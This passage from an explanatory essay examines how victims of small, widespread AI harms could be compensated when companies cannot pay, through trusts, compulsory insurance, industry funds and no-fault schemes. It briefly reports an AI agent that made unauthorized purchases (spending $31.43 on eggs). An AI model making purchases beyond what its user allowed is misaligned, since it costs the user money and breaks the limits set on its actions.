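The best projects would repair the harm the company caused. Money from Purdue can pay for addiction clinics that people can use without proving what they took decades ago. Money from a face database company could pay for a service that lets people find out whether they are in the database and helps them get their pictures removed. Many people would value that more than a 16-cent payment. If a model overcharged customers, a temporary price cut might return the money cheaply. A Los Angeles taxi company used one to settle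 an overcharging case in the 1960s. But former customers get nothing from a price cut, and a failing company may not last long enough to provide it.

Small harms can also become serious later. If a chatbot company leaks its logs, most users may only feel uneasy, while a few face blackmail years afterward. A long-lived trust makes sense in such cases because it could make small automatic payments or fund a group project right away, and keep a reserve for people who later prove serious losses. The settlement over the 2017 Equifax data breach worked partly this way, since people could claim for some identity theft losses until 2024. It also offered $125 to people who already had credit monitoring, but so many asked for it that many received only a few dollars. If the harm is small and has already ended, a single class action payment costs less than keeping trustees for 20 years.

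### Does a trust make companies careful?

A trust pays after the harm, so it can encourage care only if owners and managers expect to lose something when the court sets it up. For example, the company worth $50 million can spend $10 million to halve a 20 percent risk of causing $200 million in harm. If a trust would take the whole company, the owners gain $4 million on average by skipping the precaution, as in an ordinary bankruptcy. If the trust would take only 80 percent, they gain $5.2 million, so a more generous deal for the owners makes carelessness more attractive.

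Court-approved trusts have differed a lot in how much the companies' owners lost. Manville's trust took 80 percent of the shares, so the old shareholders lost most of the company, but the managers who had hidden the dangers of asbestos decades earlier were mostly gone. PG&E's existing shareholders kept most of the company, although its shares had already fallen from about $70 before the 2017 fires to less than $10. Despite that loss, AP reported a year after the bankruptcy that PG&E was still breaking safety promises. The Sacklers lost their company and will return more than half of the $11 billion they took out of it, though some of that $11 billion had gone to taxes.

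The injunction also makes it cheaper for a company to underestimate the harm. Manville's payments to the trust depended partly on its profits but not on the number of claims, so the extra hundreds of thousands of claims reduced what other victims received and cost the company almost nothing more. A court could require additional payments if claims exceed the forecast, but a start-up might not have the money when those payments fall due.

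Investors may also sell their shares before a court sets up a trust, as many of Character.AI's early shareholders reportedly did before its bankruptcy. If the company never becomes profitable, the trust can hold only what remains when the harm comes to light, unless someone else has already agreed to pay.

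## Can compulsory insurance supply the missing money?

Liability insurance can pay victims from the insurer's money when the company that harmed them cannot pay. An insurer collects premiums from many companies in advance and pays when one of them causes harm. Its payment normally goes only to people with covered claims, so victims do not have to share it with the company's lenders and suppliers if the company goes bankrupt. But companies that could pay little for harm themselves have the least reason to buy this insurance.

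### Why a company that cannot pay does not insure

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person who owns $10,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he pays $100 for $1,000 of cover, an accident still takes everything else he owns, so his expected cost rises to $1,090 (the premium plus a tenth of the remaining $9,900). The insurance compensates the victim for harm that would otherwise have gone unpaid, and does almost nothing for the buyer.

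The company worth $50 million is in the same position. Its app has a 20 percent chance of costing 20 million users $10 each. Insurance for the full $200 million would cost at least $40 million at a fair price, but without it the company expects to lose only $10 million.

A law can require the company to buy insurance. Suppose the insurer can see whether the company has taken the $10 million precaution, which halves the risk. The insurer charges $20 million instead of $40 million if the company has taken it, so the company gains by spending the $10 million. The company must pay the premium now, whereas it could have escaped a future loss through bankruptcy. The premium also stops launches that do more harm than good. If the app would earn only $15 million, the company will drop it, because the premium and the precaution together cost $30 million.

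A requirement for partial cover may change less. In this table, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims and can see the company's precautions:

| Cover required | Expected cost if careless | Expected cost if careful | Takes the precaution? | Each user gets, if the fault occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $14 million | No | $2.50 |
| $20 million | $13.2 million | $15.8 million | No | $3.30 |
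| $100 million | $26 million | $23 million | Yes | $6.50 |
| $200 million | $40 million | $30 million | Yes | $10.00 |

The company takes the precaution once the law requires about $57 million of cover. A $20 million requirement costs the company money and gives each user another 80 cents, but it does not make the app safer.

Even full cover does not solve the problem of victims who never claim, because an insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects. If users claim a quarter of the harm, the $10 million precaution cuts the premium by only $5 million, so the insured company skips it, as a rich company without insurance would. The law would still need class actions with a fixed total award, or higher damages, to make the premium reflect the whole loss.

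### When the insurer cannot see how careful the company is

Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a minimum asset rule, which bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a risky business. The rule keeps out the companies with the least to lose, but it does not make the others more careful. It also keeps out some poor companies whose business would do more good than harm, so Shavell found that the best minimum is always lower than the harm a company might cause.

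If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement outperforms the best minimum asset requirement. A poor company can enter the business by paying a premium, and the premium gives it a reason to be careful. Shavell notes that companies can often borrow against future profits to pay premiums, so a worthwhile business need not close for lack of cash.

If insurers cannot observe how careful policyholders are, insurance can make matters worse. The usual reason is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for an accident. Shavell also describes a less obvious effect, which applies even when an accident would bankrupt the policyholder with or without insurance. Someone with $200,000 who could cause $1 million of harm has $200,000 to lose. If he pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care.

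Suppose the company with the app is worth $100 million instead of $50 million. Without insurance it takes the precaution, because it expects to lose $19 million if it is careful and $20 million if it is careless. A new law requires its assets and insurance to add up to $200 million. It needs $125 million of cover, and an insurer that cannot check its precautions assumes it will be careless and charges $25 million. That leaves the company with $75 million to lose. Its expected cost, on top of the premium, is now $15 million if it is careless and $16.5 million if it is careful, so it stops taking the precaution. Users would receive full payment after a fault, compared with less than half before, but the fault would be twice as likely.

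A rule requiring companies to hold at least $100 million in assets would have kept this company careful, but it would also have shut out the $50 million company unless its owners put in more money.

Shavell concludes that neither compulsory insurance nor a minimum asset requirement is always better when insurers cannot observe care. Insurance is better if care makes little difference and the main problem is that too many people take up the activity. In his example, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 of harm. It is worth $15 to a third of people and $5 to the rest, so only the first group should do it. An asset minimum of $50 keeps the second group out, but also excludes people in the first group who own less than $50. If everyone has to insure instead, the premium of about $10 deters the second group, and anyone in the first group who owns at least $10 can take part.

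An AI company can often limit the size of a harm as well as its probability. For example, it might release an update to one user in a hundred and wait a week before sending it to everyone. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for precautions that reduce the size of a harm. They found that barring judgment-proof people from the activity completely could be best. Trout reads Shavell's paper and Kim and Koh's together as favoring minimum asset requirements when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size.

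Shavell also argues that compulsory insurance tends to do more harm than good when a company's victims are its own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. This argument is weak for diffuse harm, which customers often do not notice and which may fall on non-customers.

### Can insurers make companies more careful?

Insurers can influence the companies they cover by charging risky ones more, inspecting them, or refusing to insure them until they adopt certain safeguards. They can also make a company pay the first part of each loss through a deductible, or exclude whole types of harm from coverage. Some insurers also pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests.

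In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. As Trout summarizes their case, insurers have to estimate harm and decide which precautions are worthwhile before they can set a price. After selling a policy, they keep the money they would have paid out for each accident that is prevented. Lower losses also let them charge less and win customers.

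Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to reduce harm. An insurer may spend money making a company safer, only for a competitor to offer that company a lower premium the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that deductibles should not count as a way for insurers to reduce harm, because a deductible is just the part of the loss that isn't insured. They agree with Ben-Shahar and Logue that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and they think specialist insurers can be good at it.

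Liability insurers also pay for lawsuits rather than for harm, and preventing a lawsuit may be cheaper than preventing an accident. An insurer might therefore advise a company to stop keeping records of its mistakes. Insurers have more reason to do this when harm is diffuse, because victims who do not know that a model overcharged them will not sue.

### Leaking tanks, monitored drivers and hacked computers

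The clearest evidence in favor of insurers comes from the insurance of underground fuel tanks. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required tank owners, mostly gas stations, to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that met the requirement and charged safe and dangerous stations the same price. The Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund and station owners there had to buy private insurance.

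Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared Michigan, which ended its fund, with neighboring states that kept theirs. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to those states. That prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Private insurers charged less for safer tanks, so owners closed or replaced the ones likely to leak.

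The result is convincing because owners did not choose between the two systems. Wherever a subsidized fund existed, everyone had reason to use it. Michigan had also expected more leaks than other states when it closed its fund. But the study compares private insurance with cover that ignored risk, so it does not show how owners would have behaved with no insurance. An insurer can also check a tank's age and material fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether a company had tested its model properly.

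Boomhower's study of Texas drillers is closer to the problem of judgment-proof companies, because many small operators had no cover before the state required a bond or insurance. Harm fell after the requirement took effect. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work on small tank owners who would escape a fine by going bankrupt.

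Evidence from motor insurance is mixed. Trout cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. He also cites a more recent study of American drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer once monitored. Monitoring lets the insurer see how carefully people drive, as Shavell's argument requires.

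Research on pollution insurance suggests that the effect of insurance also depends on the size of the harm. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution made companies slightly more careful at best, and sometimes made them more careless. Insurance against rare and serious pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm.

Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for AI insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that companies filled in themselves. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and require measures such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Cyber insurance has become profitable, even though insurers often set prices by simple facts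 such as a company's size and industry.

Insurers in the same business have also hidden information that could have prevented later attacks. Trout describes insurers that hire lawyers after a breach to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have made this secrecy harder. An insurance requirement for AI companies would need similar disclosure rules, especially for small harms that nobody would otherwise discover.

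Cyber insurers' standard safeguards may not help much with AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, who has an interest in that conclusion because her company plans to sell insurers better evidence about AI risks.

### Trout's case for insuring catastrophes

In his December 2025 paper, Trout tries to settle the dispute over insurers with two questions. He first asks whether companies currently have weak incentives to be careful, since insurers can only help where incentives are weak. If so, he asks whether insurers would choose to strengthen those incentives, and whether they could.

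He sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and large (more than $100 million). He expects insurers to do the most good with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Companies and their founders tend to ignore such risks, and customers do not punish them for it. An insurer that might lose hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to study the risk closely. He expects insurers to do less good with other accidents, because companies learn from small, frequent ones and market pressure gives them some reason to avoid hurting customers.

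Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and sell cover for AI risks. He did the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it. Still, his conclusion that AI needs specialist insurers suits the company's business.

His framework seems to leave little room for insurance against diffuse harm, and he writes that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms". But his example is the slow decline of local newspapers, where nobody could say who harmed whom. Harms with identifiable victims fall in several parts of his scheme:

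| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A subscription app overcharges a few customers every day | AI agents regularly take other people's places in fitness classes |
| Rare, and large in total | One fault costs 20 million users $10 each | A company leaks millions of face scans |

Although the fault costs each user only $10, it costs an insurer $200 million, so Trout's reasons for expecting insurers to pay attention to large losses apply to it. Market pressure will do little to make companies more careful here, since Trout reports that they take less care when customers cannot judge how safe a product is.

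His pessimism fits a steady series of small overcharges better, because each loss is too small for an insurer to investigate and the total may stay within what the company can pay.

His findings about policy size are a more serious problem. Insurers told him that they give far more attention to policies of more than about $100 million. Smaller companies usually get standard terms and little individual inspection. Many of the companies that cannot pay for harm are small, so a mandate would matter most for companies that insurers rarely inspect closely. Shavell's case in which the insurer cannot observe how much care a company takes is probably the realistic one for them.

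Insurance could still affect how much business those companies do. Trout points out that even a crude premium usually rises with the number of users, so a company would have to pay more to expand. That could slow the growth of a risky app without making it any safer for each user.

Trout's proposal would not cover most diffuse harm. He opposes a broad mandate with limits of about $100 million, under which many AI companies would insure against small accidents. He expects that insurers under such a mandate would compete on price, make little effort and wait for claims. He would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they own jointly. This makes sense for preventing disasters, but it would miss most of the companies that could not pay their victims, such as ordinary start-ups.

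### What AI companies could buy in 2026

At the end of 2025, Trout thought existing policies probably covered most of the small AI harms seen by then. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Insurers soon began to change the wording.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which can include some invasions of privacy) arising from generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use this exclusion or their own version by April. By mid-2026 a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of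 generative AI exclusions in 49 states. This figure does not show how many businesses lost cover, because it counts records rather than policies.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that "admitted" insurers, whose policies state regulators oversee, also offered no replacement.

General liability insurance has never suited most diffuse harm, because a $10 overcharge doesn't injure anyone or damage property. A software company normally relies on errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from faulty work. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading to this insurance too, and that most policyholders have not checked their policies.

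Other insurers have not changed their wording. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, in which most policies still do not mention AI. Victims may do better with unclear wording, since a court could decide that it covers them. But a long dispute with an insurer would take time and money that a failing start-up does not have.

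Several start-ups now offer insurance designed for AI, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer. Trout says demand comes largely from business customers who are wary of young AI companies and want proof that a product is reliable. Insurance designed for that market may do little for consumers who lose a few dollars, or for strangers whose data a company has collected.

Insurers have been reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic. A large company can insure itself through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as Google and Microsoft already do. Trout expects other large AI companies to follow if insurers refuse them. A captive can satisfy some legal requirements and gives the parent better access to other insurers, but it has little independence from the managers whose risks it is supposed to check. It also adds no outside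 money on its own, so a mandate that accepted captives would do little for victims if the parent went bankrupt.

### Privacy claims and deliberate harm

Insurers began excluding privacy claims before they began excluding AI. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a tanning salon's general liability insurer had to defend it against a class action over fingerprint scans, because the policy's exclusion for certain statutory violations did not apply to the Biometric Information Privacy Act. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit made an insurer defend Wynndalco, which victims had sued for helping the Chicago police get access to Clearview AI's database. The court found a broadly worded exclusion too ambiguous to apply. Many insurers now explicitly exclude claims involving biometric data.

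Statutory damages explain much of insurers' caution. Reginald Clay's claim over his fingerprint scans shrank from $7.5 million to at most one award when Illinois changed the law. An insurer cannot sensibly price a risk that may change 1,500-fold after it sells the policy. Some policies also exclude fines and penalties, which could include much of a statutory award. A law could require cover for actual losses and leave the company to pay statutory awards, but then an insurer would pay very little to most people in a face database.

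Insurance is also a poor remedy for harm that a company intends. Policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and some states do not allow insurers to cover it. Clearview collected billions of photographs deliberately, so even if the law had required it to insure, the insurer would probably have excluded the database or refused to cover the company. A refusal could still prevent harm, because a company that could not find cover would not be allowed to operate. But insurers would then, in practice, decide whether such a business should exist.

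### Laws that require cover

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general law that makes AI companies carry liability insurance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to tell the state about their safeguards, but not to carry insurance.

The European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020. The European Commission left it out of the AI Liability Directive that it proposed in September 2022, promising only to consider it in a later review. The directive would have made it easier for victims to sue by allowing courts to make companies disclose evidence and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

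Another European law, the revised Product Liability Directive, now covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Victims will not have to prove that the producer was at fault, but they can claim only for certain harms, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. The directive does not cover a $10 overcharge or a loss of privacy, and it does not require producers to carry insurance.

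Some narrower laws do require cover. California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond for that amount, or proof that they can pay it themselves. In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay injured people first and lets it then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Both laws extend an old system of compulsory motor insurance, in which victims have obvious injuries and good reason to claim.

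South Korea has a closer precedent for small harms spread across many people. In 2019 it began requiring many online businesses that held personal data to carry insurance, or keep reserves, against data breaches. The original rules required at least 1 billion won from the largest companies, then worth about $850,000. For a company with a million users, that was about 85 cents per user. That amount may cover a few serious cases of fraud, but it gives an insurer little reason to inspect the company.

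### One fault in a thousand apps

Insurers depend on losses that do not all happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small AI companies, each with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the companies' faults are unrelated, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it can operate safely with fairly modest reserves.

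Now suppose that all 1,000 companies build their products on the same model, and that the only serious risk is a fault in that model. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. To cover that year, it would need access to $10 billion at all times. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would pay them $500 million a year, five times the expected claims. Adding more companies that use the same model would not help, because the same fault would affect them all at once.

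The real market is somewhere between these two cases. Companies write their own software, test it differently and serve different customers, but many of them rely on models from a few developers. An insurer could limit how many companies it covers that rely on the same developer's models. A law that required every AI company to buy insurance would make that harder, because insurers as a group would have to cover all of these companies.

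Insurers tend to withdraw after a large shared loss. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them $32.5 billion, and many then restricted or stopped terrorism cover. Some construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without it. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way, a compulsory insurance law would force even companies that had done nothing wrong to stop operating, unless the government or the rest of the industry stepped in.

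### What a policy limit leaves unpaid

To protect themselves from large losses, insurers usually set a limit on what a policy pays for the whole year and often a lower one for each claim. Trout gives the example of a company with a limit of $5 million per claim that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. Because all the lawsuits come from one error, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, or $50 per customer. If the breach had affected 10 million customers, the same limit would have provided 50 cents each. In many policies, the cost of defending the lawsuits also comes out of the limit.

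The limit on the insurer's payments also weakens its incentive to improve safety. Once the expected harm passes $5 million, the insurer loses no more if the breach reaches 10 million people than if it reaches 100,000, so, like a judgment-proof company, it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit. Deleting old records, for example, could make a breach smaller but might save the insurer nothing, because the smaller breach could still use up the whole limit.

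A mandate could require the coverage limit to grow with the number of users. At $10 of cover per user, a company with 20 million users would need $200 million. Premiums for errors and omissions insurance usually run from 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit, so at ordinary rates this would cost $600,000 to $6 million a year. An insurer that believed the 20 percent risk in the example would charge at least $40 million. Trout's contacts in the industry expected insurers to charge 6 to 10 percent for cover of a few hundred million dollars against AI catastrophes, and to offer none for amounts well above $500 million. A start-up with a popular free app might have to charge its users, accept fewer of them or close.

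Victims can also go uncompensated because their claims arrive too late. Under a "claims-made" policy, the insurer pays only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force or during a short extension. A failing start-up will stop paying premiums and lose its cover. If a chatbot company leaked its logs in its last month of business, users who were blackmailed three years later would have no policy to claim on. An "occurrence" policy would cover them, because it pays for harm that happened during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. Insurers dislike selling these policies for new risks because asbestos claims reached them decades after they had collected the premiums.

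## Can the rest of the industry be made to pay?

When a company fails and its insurance does not cover the harm, the money for victims could come from its competitors, its whole industry or the state. A compensation trust spends what the offender hands over, and an insurer pays only for companies that bought cover. The funds described in this section also collect from companies that did nothing wrong, which raises the question of whether careful companies should pay for careless ones.

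### Failed insurers, reactors and vaccines

American states already use this approach for insurance companies. If an insurer becomes insolvent, a state guaranty association pays the covered claims of the insurer's policyholders with money from the other insurers in the state. The association acts only after a member fails.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each plant's owner must buy $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than that $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.

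The owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that this limit could delay payments to victims. With a 5 percent surcharge, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. The public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. No American accident has yet reached the second layer. The one that produced the most claims, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

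The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program collects its money in advance. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the vaccine market, and Congress created the program in 1986 to keep the rest from leaving. The government taxes each dose at 75 cents for every disease it prevents, according to Rizek (2025), *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*. A shot against measles, mumps and rubella therefore brings in $2.25. The fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025.

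By August 2026 the program had compensated 13,310 of the 30,096 petitions it had received and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. A case takes two to three years on average. In fiscal year 2025, claimants received $142.9 million and the program paid $63.8 million in lawyers' fees and costs, or about 45 cents for each dollar claimants received.

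### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the idea of a guaranty association to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it was, and might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

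Suppose a developer causes $160 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion, and its rivals must cover the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their risk scores. Four rivals with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. If the riskiest rival had already cut its score from 4 to 2, it would have owed $15 billion.

Friedman mainly hopes his rule would lead companies to monitor each other. At present, a developer that slows down to test its model may fall behind a careless competitor. Under the rule, it would also pay for that competitor's disaster, so it would have reason to demand outside audits or share its safety tools. The companies might also set up a jointly owned insurer that gives better cover to members with higher safety standards. Agreements between rivals can violate competition law, so he suggests that the statute could explicitly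 exempt them.

He prefers to make the company that caused the harm pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything, so that it does not take more risks at their expense. But he worries that this could destroy a company in the middle of valuable safety work, or let a less scrupulous buyer take over its staff and technology. A law could instead set a fixed sum above which rivals must contribute, or let an official decide. The rivals' money could then be a loan that the company has to repay.

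Requiring a company to exhaust its own money first does not make it more careful, because it still cannot lose more than it owns. Friedman accepts this, but points out that victims bear the unpaid loss today and can do little about it. Rivals could do more, because they understand the technology and would have billions of dollars at stake.

### Paying the state for a guarantee

Rivals may not have enough money either, so Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government guarantee. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to buy an indemnity, a promise to cover their liability. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the risk.

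Trout thinks the government would struggle to estimate that risk by itself, because developers know more about their models. He would survey independent experts and the developers every year using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 5 percent to call a risk high, and 20 percent do, those who called it high earn a bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if most others do. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

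The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the formula he recommends, ten developers giving $1 million each would raise $100 million for a project, while one developer giving $10 million would raise only that $10 million.

Trout criticizes the fees that the US government used to charge for its nuclear guarantee because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so owners could not lower them by running their plants more safely. Friedman's formula has a similar weakness, since computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a company is. Trout also recommends tying his own fee to computing power. His survey could make the fee reflect how careful each developer is only if it asked about safeguards as well as the size of models.

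### When the harm is small and constant

As written, neither proposal would cover most diffuse harm. A start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's model would not train a model large enough to trigger Trout's fee, and it would not belong to Friedman's group of leading developers. Lawmakers could extend the rules to such companies, but that would change the incentives.

The $50 million company's app has a 20 percent chance of costing its users $200 million, and the company could halve that chance for $10 million. If its rivals had to cover the $150 million that it could not pay, they would expect to lose $30 million. If they paid for the precaution, they would spend $10 million and expect to lose another $15 million, so they would save $5 million. Five rivals would save $1 million each and might well pay for it. If there were 1,000 rivals, each would save $5,000, and none would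 have much reason to find out what the company was doing.

This problem would be smaller if model suppliers had to cover the shortfall. There are only a few large suppliers, and they can refuse to serve a careless customer. But they would also pay for faults in billing systems and databases that they never see.

The rivals would also lose interest if few victims claimed. If users claimed only a quarter of their $200 million, the company could pay them itself, and its rivals would owe nothing. Friedman acknowledges that his plan depends on courts holding companies liable. For small harms spread across many people, that usually requires a class action or a public authority that sues for the whole loss.

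Small, frequent harms leave a record, whereas nobody has statistics on AI disasters. Trout has to rely on experts' estimates for those. A fund that handled thousands of complaints about unauthorized purchases could see which companies caused the most and charge them more, but only for harm it could trace. If criminals used an unknown AI tool to steal people's bank logins, the fund could compensate the victims but could not charge the responsible company more.

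The money should also come in before any harm occurs. A promise to pay after an accident is worth something from the owner of a nuclear plant but very little from a start-up with six months of cash. A charge on each user, like the tax on each vaccine dose, would raise money while the company was still operating. At 5 cents a month for each of 100 million users, it would raise $60 million a year.

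### What a claimant would have to prove

A no-fault fund pays people whether or not anyone was careless. Supporters see it as a way to compensate people without having to show what went wrong inside an AI system, which is difficult. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in only 65 of the AI incidents it examined, or about 6 percent.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers such a fund for harm by AI agents. Claimants would have to show only that they suffered a listed type of harm, such as a purchase they did not authorize. In one example, a *Washington Post* reporter's OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. The reporter would not need to explain why OpenAI's safeguards had failed.

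Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposes a state-backed fund for a narrower group, people harmed by products tested in regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised trials in which the government temporarily relaxes some rules. Claimants would have to show that the AI system caused their harm, but would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Tran argues that the state should help pay because it designs the trials and may have suspended the rules that a victim would otherwise accuse the company of breaking.

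Proving the cause can still be hard, and the vaccine program shows how much the rules of proof matter. Its table lists injuries and the period in which the first symptoms of each must appear. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. Claimants whose injuries don't fit must prove the link themselves. The program added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) that the program compensated 77 percent of the cases it decided in the ten years to 2025, up from 28 percent in the previous ten. KFF attributes the rise partly to the additions to the table.

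A separate program covers Covid-19 vaccines and has no such table for them. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims about those vaccines and found only 95 people eligible. The missing table explains only part of the difference, because the program also requires a serious injury and the evidence may have been weaker in many of those cases.

A table for AI harms could presume, for example, that an agent made any unusual purchase that occurred while the agent was logged in to the customer's account. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests setting insurance premiums using records of what users and agents did, and a fund could use the same records to check claims. It would be much harder to write a rule for a person whose insurance premium rose by $10 because of a faulty scoring model, since that person may not know that a model was involved.

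Even when nobody is arguing about fault, small claims may not be worth handling one at a time. For AI agents that handle money, Haykel suggests a trial fund that would cover only losses above a minimum. The minimum would reduce administrative costs, but it could exclude the eggs and most other diffuse harm. A fund for small losses would have to rely on automatic payments instead.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that people should insure themselves against unexpected AI injuries, as they do against car accidents and medical bills, because private insurance is more efficient than liability without fault. This could work for a serious injury. But few people would buy a policy against a $10 overcharge, and the insurance would give the company no reason to prevent one.

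### Who pays for careless companies?

If participation were voluntary, the safest companies might leave to avoid paying for the others, as Haykel points out. The levy would then rise for those that stayed, and more would leave. A law can prevent this by making every company join, but careful companies may still pay too much.

The existing schemes do little to solve this. The owner of each large reactor owes the same share of an accident's costs, however well they run it, and the vaccine tax does not depend on a product's safety record. Michigan's switch to risk-priced insurance for fuel tanks suggests that flat charges like these lead to more accidents.

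The obvious reply is to charge each company according to its record. Friedman cites the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits and charges banks according to measures of their risk. Suppose 100 AI companies of the same size each cause $500,000 of harm a year, and each could cut that to $100,000 by spending $200,000 on care. The table shows the yearly cost to one company if the other 99 remain careless:

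| How the fund sets the levy | Cost if careless | Cost if careful | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $500,000 | $696,000 | No |
| Half equal shares, half the company's own record | $500,000 | $498,000 | Barely |
| Entirely the company's own record | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

If companies split the levy equally, a company that takes care pays the full $200,000 cost itself but lowers each company's levy, including its own, by only $4,000. Taking care is worthwhile for the company only if at least about half of its levy depends on its own record.

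But a new company has no record, and a failing one may close before its levy goes up. The fund could also base charges on precautions it can check, as *Acting with AI* recommends for insurers, and collect a deposit from new companies. Careful companies would still have to pay for those that failed, because otherwise the failed companies' victims would get nothing.

A levy on the industry can also leave taxpayers exposed. In her paper on borderless AI harms, Tran warns that state support may let companies keep their profits while the public bears their losses. She finds that few scholars favor full state backing unless the government is closely involved in the risky activity. Trout replies that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they should agree on terms and charge for it beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes layers of cover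 for AI catastrophes similar to those in the nuclear scheme, reports that the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest net income. The case for a government guarantee is weaker when each person loses $10, because a government could easily let such losses go unpaid.

### Keeping small companies out

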